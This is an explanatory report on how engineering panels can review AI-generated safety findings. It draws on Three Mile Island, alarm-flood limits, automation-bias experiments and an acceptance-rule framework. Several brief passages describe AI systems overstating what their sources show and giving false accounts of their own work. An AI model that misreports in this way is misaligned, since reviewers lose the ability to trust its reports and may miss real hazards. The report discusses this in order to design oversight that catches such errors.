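On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania correctly opened to release pressure but then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a light in the control room showed only that the control system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed, and did not heed other signs that it was open. They also cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100 because they feared overfilling the system. The reactor core was severely damaged. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the water running.

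More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. Alarms were lit even on ordinary days, and a shift supervisor told the President's Commission that there had never been fewer than 52. The firm that designed the plant had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it.

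The instruments also did not directly show that the cooling water was turning to steam, as the President's Commission noted. The operators had to work this out by combining the pressure and temperature readings. The Commission also blamed poor training and confusing procedures, so a better control panel alone might not have prevented the accident.

An AI system can easily report more than its source shows. For example, it may read "high-temperature alarm" in a HAZOP table and report that the alarm protects against overheating, when the table shows only that somebody listed the alarm. It may also report that an action is complete because a database entry says "closed", though all it knows is that somebody changed the entry. A finding should state what the source directly shows and mark anything beyond that as an inference.

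### How many alarms are too many?

Industry now has numerical limits for alarms. The best-known guidance is EEMUA 191, from an association of companies that use industrial equipment. According to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024), the two international standards on the subject, ISA 18.2 and IEC 62682, are aligned with it. Emerson, which makes control systems, publishes a table of limits based largely on EEMUA 191:

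| Measure, per operator | Target | Action needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in 10 minutes | 1 to 2 | More than 3 |
| Average alarms in a day | Fewer than 288 | More than 432 |
| Share of 10-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Less than 1% | More than 5% |

The table is undated and a new edition of EEMUA 191 came out in December 2024, so anyone setting limits for a plant should check the figures against the new edition. The IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, uses the term "alarm flood" for more alarms than an operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. By this measure, the operators at Three Mile Island faced at least ten times as many alarms as the threshold for a flood.

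These limits do not apply directly to a panel, which reads findings over hours or weeks and can ask for more time. But the same reasoning gives a panel its own limit:

number of findings = time available for checking ÷ time per check.

A panel that has six hours and spends 20 minutes on each finding can check 18. It could check all 17 flags from the high threshold, but the 59 flags from the low one would take almost 20 hours. The organisation would then have to provide more time, raise the threshold or combine findings. If 30 HAZOP rows all rely on one faulty assumption about a thermometer, the AI system should report one fault and list the 30 rows, so that the panel has one question to settle.

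### What belongs in a fault report

Take the invented chemical reactor whose high-temperature alarm and cooling-valve controller share a thermometer. An AI system might report: "The temperature protection may have common-cause issues. Consider reviewing instrument independence." A reviewer could not tell which instruments to look at, and a panel could close the finding by recording that it had considered the matter. A better version would have eight fields:

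| Field | Finding |
|---|---|
| What is wrong | The high-temperature alarm and the cooling-valve controller use the same thermometer, TT-101. The alarm gives no protection if TT-101 sticks at a low reading. |
| Where | HAZOP table, cooling-water line, "no flow", safeguards column. |
| Evidence and source | Instrument diagram 07, revision C, shows one signal line running from TT-101 to both devices. It shows no other thermometer on the vessel. |
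| Consequence | If TT-101 sticks low, the controller closes the valve and the alarm stays silent. The reaction can run away and burst the vessel. Only the relief valve remains as a safeguard. |
| Confidence and its basis | High, because the drawing shows the connection directly. Engineers have checked 40 earlier findings of this type and confirmed 34. |
| Not examined | The plant itself, any changes since revision C, and whether the relief valve is large enough. |
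| What would disprove it | A second thermometer connected to the alarm, on a newer drawing or in the plant. |
| Decision for the panel | Stop counting the alarm as a safeguard for this cause. Decide before approval whether to give it its own thermometer. |

Nobody seems to have tested this whole form on a review panel, so the evidence for it comes from accidents and from experiments on individual fields of the form.

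When describing a fault, an AI system should name one defect and the function it threatens. "Common-cause issues" is only a category, so two reviewers could agree that such issues exist while thinking of different instruments.

The location has to be exact, because a wrong one can do more harm than a wasted check. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested professional airport screeners with an aid that drew a red frame around possible explosives in X-ray images. For some screeners, the aid sometimes framed a harmless area when the bag contained a gun or knife elsewhere. These screeners missed more knives, probably because the frame drew their attention away from the rest of the image. The screeners had only 15 seconds per bag, so the effect may be weaker in a document review. Still, a false finding about one HAZOP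 row could distract a panel from a real fault in the next row.

The evidence field needs the document's revision as well as its number, because an AI system may have read an old drawing. The consequence field should give each step from the fault to the harm, so that reviewers do not have to combine the facts themselves, as the operators at Three Mile Island had to do with pressure and temperature. It should also describe the harm in words that a manager from another discipline would understand. Thiokol's chart about "secondary seal capability" did not do this before the Challenger launch.

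Naming an observation that would disprove a finding gives the reviewer something definite to look for. If the AI system cannot name one, the finding is probably too vague to act on.

In the last field, the AI system has to ask for a decision, but even a clear request can fail. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer at the company that supplied the reactor warned that operators in an earlier incident had wrongly turned off the emergency cooling. He strongly urged his company to send operators clear instructions, but none followed. The commission that investigated the accident described a lack of "closure", meaning that people raised safety questions and sometimes studied them but did not resolve them. An organisation should therefore add to each finding the name of the person who must answer it and the date the answer is due.

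All this should fit on a page, and supporting calculations can go in an attachment. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that in experiments with 301 people, Steyvers and colleagues found that longer AI explanations made readers more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right.

### "Nothing found" and "not checked"

A report that lists only faults does not show whether an unlisted item was examined. Suppose the checker with the low threshold received documents for only 600 of the 1,000 items, and the ten faults are spread evenly. It examines six of the faulty items and misses 0.6 of them on average. About 0.1% of the examined items that it did not flag have a fault, compared with 1% of the 400 items it never examined, which is about nine times the rate. A reader who cannot tell these two groups apart does not know where to search.

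At Three Mile Island, according to operators' testimony, a maintenance tag covered an indicator light for one of the valves in the emergency water supply to the steam generators. An operator who saw no light at that spot had learned nothing about the valve. In an AI report, a blank next to an item is just as uninformative. Each item needs an explicit status:

| Status | Example |
|---|---|
| Fault found | The reactor's high-temperature alarm shares thermometer TT-101 with the valve controller. |
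| Checked, nothing found | Compared the other 13 alarms with instrument diagram 07, revision C. None shares a sensor with a controller. |
| Checked, unable to decide | The diagram does not show where the stirrer alarm gets its signal. |
| Not checked | Electrical drawings, which were not among the files supplied. |

An AI system that reports "checked, nothing found" should always describe the check. The comparison in the table could not reveal the shared electrical supply that causes the power-cut hazard, but a reader told only "no faults found" might think it could. The system should also report the checker's miss rate, if anyone has measured it with seeded faults.

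The "not checked" entries should come from a log of the files the software opened, because a language model's account of its own work may be false. The log can show that the model received a drawing, but not that it used the drawing correctly. Similarly, the light at Three Mile Island showed that a signal had been sent to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed.

### Stated confidence and hedged wording

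Hedged wording helps people if the hedges fall on the answers that are wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to all the wrong AI answers and none of the correct ones. People then accepted 34% of the wrong answers, down from 59%, while their acceptance of correct answers hardly changed (74% compared with 79%).

The researchers could place the hedges perfectly only because they already knew the correct answers. In another condition, they placed hedges based on the AI system's uncertainty, measured by entropy, which is high when a system spreads its probability over several answers. This put hedges on 29 wrong answers and 13 correct ones. People's acceptance of those 13 correct answers fell from 87% to 49%, and overall they could tell right from wrong about as well as people who saw no hedges. A checker that writes "may" and "potential"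 in every finding would probably do worse still, because its hedges would carry no information.

An AI system's stated certainty also affects how sure people feel about their own decisions. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the system expressed high certainty and 5.6 when it expressed low certainty. The difference was small but consistent across the types of explanation tested. When the system's advice was wrong, participants' confidence was still about 5.7, so they had little sense of when it had misled them.

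A confidence figure is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the findings marked "80%" turn out to be real. An organisation can check this only by recording which findings engineers confirmed, and that record is better evidence of reliability than the model's wording. A small record leaves a lot of doubt. If engineers have confirmed 34 of 40 findings, the observed rate is 85%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 93%.

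An AI checker should have a separate track record for each type of finding, because it may be very good at spotting shared thermometers and poor at proposing missing hazards. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people sorted shapes with help from automated aids of different reliability. An aid's reliability affected people's performance less when the aids were mixed at random than when each aid had its own session. Sorting shapes is very different from engineering, but the result suggests that a panel should receive findings grouped by type, with each type's track record at the top of its group.

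A confidence percentage may matter less to experienced staff than to students in a laboratory. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed railway signallers in Britain working with an automatic route-setting system. The signallers' understanding of the system contributed more to their trust in it than its reliability did. This is a good reason to state both a confidence figure and its basis, such as "read directly from the drawing" or "inferred from a similar plant".

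The reviewer's confidence matters at least as much as the AI system's. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered a question, rated their confidence and then saw an AI answer. When the answers differed, the least confident people adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time and the most confident 35.9%. This analysis was post hoc and had only 27 participants, so the exact figures are uncertain. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own ability tended to reject AI advice they should have taken.

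A fault that has survived until the review may well be one that an experienced engineer is sure isn't there. The AI system probably won't change that engineer's mind by raising its stated confidence from 80% to 90%, but it might by giving the number of a drawing that the engineer can open in a minute. Confident people are often right, and an expert should not defer to an AI system merely because it disagrees.

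## How can a reviewer test an AI finding, and do explanations help?

An explanation helps a reviewer when it makes a finding quicker to check. If it only makes the finding sound reasonable, people tend to accept more of the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. A reviewer can test a finding by tracing it to its source, recomputing it, varying an assumption, looking for a counterexample, or writing down what evidence would show it is wrong. These tests take time, so it helps to know which parts of an analysis ordinary software can check and which need an engineer's judgement.

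### Explanations that increased agreement

In early studies, people made better decisions with an AI that explained its advice than they did alone, but this doesn't show that the explanations helped them notice bad reasoning, as researchers had long hoped. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was usually far more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their accuracy, whether or not they understood its reasons.

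Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's answer.

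On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Accuracy rose to 89% when people saw the AI's answer and confidence, and was 88% when they also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, explanations did not make people less accurate when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were easy to spot.

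In 2023, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations protect professionals from a bad model (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*). The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to The Hospitalist. They read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. About half the participants, chosen at random, saw explanations with the AI's predictions.

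According to Stein's summary in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (2026), accurate AI raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points when its predictions came with explanations. The 2.2-point difference could be due to chance. Stein, who works on nuclear policy at the Breakthrough Institute, uses the trial to argue that explanations will not protect nuclear safety reviewers from automation bias. He may well be right, but he acknowledges little direct evidence from nuclear review, which takes months and has several layers of checking.

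The trial also does not show whether better explanations would have worked. Jabbour told Michigan Medicine that explanation tools still needed a lot of work before they could show clinicians, in terms they understand, why a model makes a particular decision.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offered a reason for the disappointing results. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little incentive to check it.

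They tested this with mazes in five studies with 731 people. A simulated AI suggested which of four exits was correct, and it was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the mistake.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people with the route accepted fewer wrong exits. Following a line through a maze of that size is much faster than solving it. The researchers then gave other people the same route in words ("left, up, right"), and the benefit disappeared. The words contained the same information, but people had to work out where each step went.

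In a follow-up with 15 participants, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

These results fit the earlier calculation of when a check is worth making. A reviewer can accept a finding, check it with the help of the explanation, or redo the analysis. If *p* is the chance of an error, *L* the loss if it goes through, *c* the cost of the check and *d* the share of errors that the check finds, the average cost of each choice is

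*c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*.

For a reviewer who simply accepts the finding, *c* and *d* are both zero. Suppose that 5% of findings are wrong and an error costs 100 hours of rework:

| Choice | Time spent | Errors found | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the finding | 0 hours | 0% | 5 hours |
| Redo the analysis | 8 hours | 90% | 8.5 hours |
| Check a long written rationale | 6 hours | 80% | 7 hours |
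| Check a drawing with the fault marked on it | 1 hour | 80% | 2 hours |

With only the written rationale, accepting the finding still takes the least time on average, counting time lost to errors, so the explanation doesn't change the reviewer's best choice. With the marked drawing, checking takes the least time. If an error would waste 1,000 hours, all three kinds of check take less time on average than acceptance, so the reviewer should check even if the AI explains nothing.

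The maze task suited explanations unusually well, because a line drawn through a wall is clearly an error. Errors in a safety argument are seldom so obvious, and the text that a language model attaches to a HAZOP row is more like the route described in words than the highlighted line. The experiments show that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but they don't show that a written rationale will.

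Experiments with experts have also had mixed results. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, found that experts did better on visual inspection tasks when a heatmap marked the relevant parts of the image. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. A heatmap probably helps most when the expert would otherwise have to search a large image and can recognise a defect on sight.

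### Sources, contradictions and opposing arguments

Language models can give fluent reasons for wrong answers as easily as for right ones. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with prepared answers from a fictional model, half of them wrong. They varied what came with each answer:

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
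|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Links to sources | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| Explanation and links | 76.9% | 79.9% |

Participants accepted so many wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while links to sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Without links, participants rated explanations of wrong and right answers almost equally (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7), so they could not tell whether an answer was correct by how good its explanation seemed.

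Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a link. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. The links may not explain the whole difference, because careful people may open more of them. Even people who opened a source, usually an accurate one, accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time. A citation in an AI finding therefore doesn't count as a check until somebody has opened the document and compared it with the claim.

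Some of the wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted them. For example, one answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. Contradictions made people less likely to accept a wrong answer, but they still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradiction, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent explanation. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions.

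A reviewer can also ask the AI to argue against its own answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on 125 high-school graduates, using science and maths problems most of them could not solve. Half the AI's answers were wrong. Their results imply that people accepted about 54% of the wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 58% when they also saw an argument for it, and 47% when they saw arguments for and against.

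Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of 11 points could be luck. People who saw the two-sided arguments also accepted more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer (68% compared with 61%), so the arguments did not just make them more suspicious. People who saw the model's full reasoning accepted 76% of the right answers, but they accepted about as many wrong ones as people who saw no explanation.

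There is still little evidence about how explanations affect plant operators. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) examines how machine-written explanations of an automated agent's behaviour go wrong. The researchers assume that a fluent but wrong explanation misleads the operator who reads it, but acknowledge that they have not tested this. They think a test with even ten participants would give a first answer.

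### Five tests on one FMEA row

Suppose an AI system writes this row for the invented reactor:

| Component | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Controls | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling-water pump | Stops | Bearing seizes | Reaction runs away above 120°C | High-temperature alarm at 90°C; operator stops the chemical feed | 9 | 2 | 2 | 36 |

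The AI adds an explanation. Maintenance record M-12 shows one seized bearing in 20 years. Without cooling, the contents warm by 2°C a minute, so the operator has 15 minutes after the alarm and needs only 10. The explanation sounds reasonable, and a busy panel could easily accept it.

The reviewer first traces the figures to their sources. Record M-12 exists and concerns the right pump, but it covers only five years because the pump is newer than the rest of the plant. One seizure in five years raises the occurrence rating from 2 to 4 on the company's scale. Finding this takes a few minutes, but a reviewer who only confirmed that M-12 exists would have missed it.

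Next, the reviewer recomputes the warming rate with the plant's heat-balance program, which engineers have already validated. The vessel holds 6,000 kg of liquid, each kilogram needs 2.5 kilojoules to warm by 1°C, and the reaction gives off 500 kilowatts. The rate is

500 ÷ (6,000 × 2.5) ≈ 0.033°C a second,

or 2°C a minute. Warming from 90°C to 120°C takes 15 minutes, so the AI's arithmetic is correct.

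A second language model would be a poor substitute for the program, because two models can easily agree on the same mistake. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models which found that their errors overlap substantially, and that the errors of the larger and more accurate models are highly correlated.

The reviewer then varies an assumption. The calculation assumes that the reaction gives off heat at a constant rate, but many reactions go about twice as fast for every 10°C of warming. In that case the contents warm by 2°C a minute at 90°C, 4°C at 100°C and 8°C at 110°C, and the time from 90°C to 120°C is

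10 ÷ (2 × ln 2) × (1 − 1/8) ≈ 6.3 minutes.

The operator needs ten minutes, so the alarm comes too late. Recomputing could not have exposed this, because the program used the same assumption as the AI. The reviewer only needs to establish whether the contents could warm by more than 3°C a minute on average, because above that rate the operator runs out of time.

To look for a counterexample, the reviewer lists other ways the pump could stop and asks whether the alarm would sound in each case. A power cut would also stop the stirrer. Unreacted chemical would then collect in the vessel without giving off much heat, so the temperature may stay below 90°C and the alarm may stay silent until the power returns. This case disproves the claim that the alarm gives warning whenever the pump stops. Finding no such case would have been weaker evidence, and its value would have depended on how many ways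 of stopping the pump the reviewer had thought of.

Finally, the reviewer states what would defeat the claim. People who review assurance cases, which are structured arguments like the safety case, call a specific doubt of this kind a defeater. It can concern the claim, the evidence for it, or the step from one to the other. Take the claim "the alarm lets an operator prevent a runaway if the pump stops":

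- The claim is false if the contents can reach 120°C before anyone stops the feed.
- The evidence is unsound if the thermometer reads low.
- The evidence is sound but insufficient if the alarm sounds in time and the night shift has silenced it.

The reviewer has to answer each defeater with evidence or record it as open. Listing the defeaters before looking at the results makes it harder to explain away a bad result. If Columbia's engineers had written beforehand that the Crater model was invalid for debris larger than its test pieces, they would have found it harder to treat its output as conservative.

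After the five tests, the panel can no longer rely on the alarm. If the panel raises the detection rating from 2 to 8, the priority number rises from 36 to 9 × 4 × 8 = 288, and an automatic low-flow trip that stops the feed looks much more urgent.

Reviewers don't have time to run all these checks on 200 rows. Tracing is quick enough to do for most rows that cite a source, while the heat balance and the search through the electrical drawings make more sense for severe hazards. Only the search for counterexamples is likely to help find a hazard that the draft omits.

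### An acceptance rule for each piece of work

Organisations often plan to have an engineer approve everything the AI produces. Puxue Tan of Queen's University Belfast proposed a more selective approach in October 2026. It divides a project into small units of work and gives each unit its own acceptance rule before the AI starts:

| Type | How the unit's result is produced or accepted | What the rule guarantees |
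|---|---|---|
| A | Software checks the AI's output against an approved, precisely written rule | Accepted outputs satisfy that rule, provided the software is sound |
| B | The output has to score above a threshold that engineers have set from past cases | The error rate among accepted outputs is below a chosen limit, with a stated confidence |
| C | An authorised engineer accepts an AI draft, or writes the result with AI advice | A named person made the decision |
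| D | An established tool does the work without AI | The existing evidence for the tool still applies |
| E | People do the work without AI | No AI output enters the result |

An organisation chooses the type by checking a series of conditions in order. If an established tool already does the job and AI would add nothing worthwhile, it keeps the tool (type D). If AI cannot contribute or is not permitted to, people do the work (type E). If AI may advise but its output may not become the final result, an engineer writes the result (type C). Otherwise, the organisation uses type A if it has a sound automatic check, type B if it has a calibrated threshold, and type C if it has neither, with an engineer approving the AI's draft. Each AI output that could fail its check needs a fallback, such as another attempt or an engineer doing the work by hand.

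One FMEA row can contain several units. A spreadsheet should multiply the three ratings (type D). A program could check each equipment tag in the AI's output against the plant's equipment list (type A), which would have caught the invented standby pump P-102. An engineer has to decide whether the effect and the severity rating are right (type C).

Type B needs far more data than most projects have. In the simplest case, engineers examine *k* accepted outputs, find no errors, and want 95% confidence that the error rate is at most *α*. They need

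(1 − *α*)^*k* ≤ 0.05,

which takes 299 outputs for an error rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. They also have to calibrate again when the model changes materially. A company that processes thousands of similar inspection reports might manage this, but a team designing one chemical plant could not.

The guarantee for type C is weaker than many managers would expect. Tan points out that it covers only who approved the work. The engineer may still have missed the error, for the reasons shown in the automation-bias experiments.

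### The wing-spar case

Tan tried the framework on a structural analysis of a wing spar, the main beam that runs along a wing. The spar segment was tapered aluminium with stiffeners and weight-saving holes. Tan divided the analysis into 17 units, of which one was type A, six were type D and ten were type C.

In the type A unit, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program to generate the spar's three-dimensional shape, without access to the checking software or to a reference program that an engineer had adopted. Before the run, Tan had tested the checker on 32 cases, including deliberately altered versions of the reference program, and it correctly accepted or rejected each one. Reviewers can be tested in much the same way, with seeded faults. The AI's program passed all 23 checks of its geometry and validity on the first attempt. If it had failed three times, an engineer would have written the program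 instead.

Established software then calculated the stresses by finite-element analysis, which divides a part into a mesh of small pieces and computes the stress in each. If the pieces are too large, the answer can be badly wrong, so engineers repeat the calculation with smaller pieces until the answer stops changing much, which they call convergence. Tan had decided in advance to accept a change in stress of at most 5% between the medium and fine meshes.

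In the flange, the flat strip along the edge of the spar, the stress measure rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals, a change of 25.9% relative to the finer result. Even the higher value was only about half the metal's limit of 469 megapascals. Someone who looked only at that final number would have approved it, although the stress was still rising. If each further refinement had raised it by the same proportion, it would have exceeded the limit at the third. The stress in the stiffeners had not converged either, with a change of 16.4%.

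The software therefore returned "not converged" for all four stress criteria and referred them to engineering judgement, in this study Tan's own. The same rules passed the buckling criteria, because those results had converged and were well above the required threshold.

Tan had expected an unrealistic stress peak where the model clamps the spar at its root, so the stress rule excluded that region. The highest remaining stress was at the opposite end, where the model applies the load, and the rule did not cover this case. A later check of the middle of the flange found a change of only about 0.2%, which suggests that the problem was confined to the ends. Tan reported this but did not change the verdict, because rewriting the rule after seeing the result would have defeated the purpose of fixing it in advance.

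The case shows that the framework can work on a real calculation and can hold back a result that looks favourable. However, it was a single run by the person who designed the framework, chose the criteria and made the final judgements. It had no comparison with an ordinary review, so nobody knows whether the framework finds more faults or saves time. Tan acknowledges that one accepted program does not show how often the AI would succeed.

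### What a passed check leaves open

A requirement such as "the spar must be strong enough" is in ordinary language. Before software can check it, people have to turn it into a precise rule and write a program that applies the rule. Errors can enter at both steps. Engineers can test the program thoroughly and sometimes prove that it applies the rule correctly. They usually cannot prove that the rule captures everything the requirement meant, because the requirement was never precise.

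The 23 checks covered properties such as hole positions, outlines and total size. They could not establish whether the shape suited the analysis or the purpose of the design, so Tan made that a separate decision for an engineer. The silent defects in the coding-agent experiment came from the same limitation.

Tan's mathematics shows how much this gap matters for work that recurs often enough to have error rates. Suppose the checking software applies its rule perfectly, and the fallback handles rejected outputs as well as the old process would have. Compared with the old process, the share of results that meet the requirement then changes by

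*a* × (*q* − *g*),

where *a* is the share of AI outputs that the software accepts, *q* is the old process's error rate on those same items, and *g* is the share of accepted outputs that satisfy the rule but not the requirement.

If the software accepts 90% of outputs, and 5% of those miss the requirement whereas engineers would have made errors on 3% of them, the share of good results changes by 0.9 × (0.03 − 0.05) = −0.018. This is a fall of 1.8 percentage points, even though the software never misapplies its rule. Using the engineers' overall error rate for *q* would also be misleading, because the software may accept mostly easy items, on which engineers seldom make mistakes.

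Automatic checks can also narrow what people look at. Suppose software checks the equipment tags and arithmetic in an FMEA, and the panel asks its engineers to concentrate on the severity ratings. Then nobody is assigned to check whether the high-temperature alarm would sound during a power cut. Tan therefore requires evidence that the separate units together cover the whole requirement. No program can supply all of this evidence, so an engineer has to compare the list of checks with the original requirement to find what is missing.

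## Does a group catch what one reviewer misses?

A group usually catches more faults than one reviewer, but often far fewer than you would expect from its size. The gain depends on how hard each person checks and whether they miss different faults. People may check less carefully when they know someone else is checking, and an AI draft can lead a whole panel to overlook the same fault. Adding more AI reviewers does not fully solve this, because different models often make the same mistakes.

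### The arithmetic

Suppose three reviewers can each catch 80% of the faults in a design. How many faults get past all three depends on what else is true of them:

| Three reviewers | Faults that all three miss |
|---|---|
| Each catches 80%, independently of the others | 0.2³ = 0.8% |
| Each relaxes and catches 50%, still independently | 0.5³ = 12.5% |
| Each catches 80%, except that the AI draft hides 30% of faults from all of them | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2³ ≈ 31% |

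In general, the share of faults that a group misses is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*^*n*,

where *s* is the share that nobody in the group can see, *m* is the share of the remaining faults that each person misses, and *n* is the number of people.

Together, the relaxed reviewers still catch 87.5% of the faults, which is better than one attentive person working alone. The reviewers with a shared blind spot catch only 69%, so a single reviewer who had never seen the AI draft would do better than all three combined. Adding people barely helps, because even ten reviewers with that blind spot would miss 30%.

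A manager could easily overlook a blind spot like this. Each of the three affected reviewers catches 56% of all faults. A manager who measured that rate and assumed the reviewers' misses were independent would expect the group to miss 0.44³, or about 8.5%, of faults, but it misses 31%. To find the true figure, the manager has to record which faults each reviewer missed as well as how many.

Adding reviewers can also fail to help if each one relaxes. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) describes a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. In that calculation, groups of two or three do better than one person, but larger groups do worse and worse. If the 15% means percentage points and a lone reviewer catches 80% of faults, two or three people catch about 88%, four catch 82% and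 five catch 67%.

Nobody has shown that engineers relax this much. Most panels, such as HAZOP teams, include specialists who look for different things. They may relax less, because people tend to make more effort when nobody else can do their part. But if only the electrical engineer can spot that the pump and the stirrer share a power supply, a team of any size has only one chance of catching that fault.

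### Crews and second checkers

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested whether two people catch more of an automated aid's mistakes than one in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). The comparison was part of the test of remedies on 144 students, 48 of whom flew the simulated aircraft alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

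According to Skitka's report to NASA, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Adding a second person did not significantly change either number. If two people had each missed events at that rate independently, a pair would have missed only about 0.6 of the six. A companion study found that professional pilots flying in pairs also made these errors, but it included no pilots flying alone for comparison.

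The experiment did not measure how closely each person watched, so it cannot show whether the pairs relaxed or the co-pilots were just busy with their sums. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey therefore recorded each check. Their 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which an automated system diagnosed the state of each reaction chamber and chose what to do. Participants could verify each of its 144 decisions by opening two readings. Some were solely responsible for this, while others believed they shared the job with the person at the next workstation and that only the pair's joint result would count.

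People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 decisions, while people working in pairs each checked 85. Together, the two members of a pair covered 125, which was not statistically significantly more than one person working alone. Two people checking independently at the solo rate would have covered about 137. Because the study had so few participants, it is weak evidence that pairs have no advantage, but it is good evidence that each member checked less than someone working alone.

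*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments in which people monitored an automated system that sometimes failed. People who shared the monitoring with a partner found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs' combined results were no better than one person's. This drop in effort, known as social loafing, disappeared when participants expected feedback on their own performance, and pairs then did better than individuals.

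Whether a 25% drop cancels the benefit of a second person depends on how good each person is alone. If someone working alone finds a share *h* of the failures, an independent pair in which each member finds 25% fewer will find

1 − (1 − 0.75*h*)².

The pair finds more than one person working alone only if *h* is below 8/9, or about 89%. At *h* = 40%, the pair finds 51%, which is a useful gain. At *h* = 80%, it finds 84%, so the organisation pays for two people who find little more than one would alone. Loafing therefore does the most damage on tasks that a single careful person already does well.

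In harder tasks, second checkers have been much more useful. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched for a letter E hidden in noisy images that resembled mammograms. One image in ten contained a target. People working alone found 40% of the targets. Pairs who inspected the same images one after the other, without seeing each other's marks, found 71% between them. The combined results of two people working alone would have been about 64%, so there was no sign of loafing. The pairs raised more false alarms, three per 320 images compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

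In another experiment, the second inspector could see marks that supposedly came from the first. The marks were perfect for 240 images and then stopped, although targets continued to appear. Second inspectors spent about 7 seconds on each image, and first inspectors spent nearly 9. Second inspectors still found 34% of the unmarked targets, close to the 36% that people found alone. The pairs together found 67%.

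The results were better partly because several participants found each target and people mostly missed different ones, which is when a group has an advantage over a single reviewer. Participants also had no other tasks to do. In earlier experiments on chemical quality control, participants did three tasks at once, and second checkers who saw a reliable partner's results checked considerably less themselves. The pairs still found more defects than people working alone.

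Cymek describes a document-checking study that is probably the closest comparison with a review panel. People who checked a document after a highly reliable reviewer spent less time on it and missed more errors. This did not happen when the first reviewer was less reliable. An engineer who reads a worksheet after a good AI checker is in much the same position as someone who followed the reliable reviewer.

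### Inspecting after a robot

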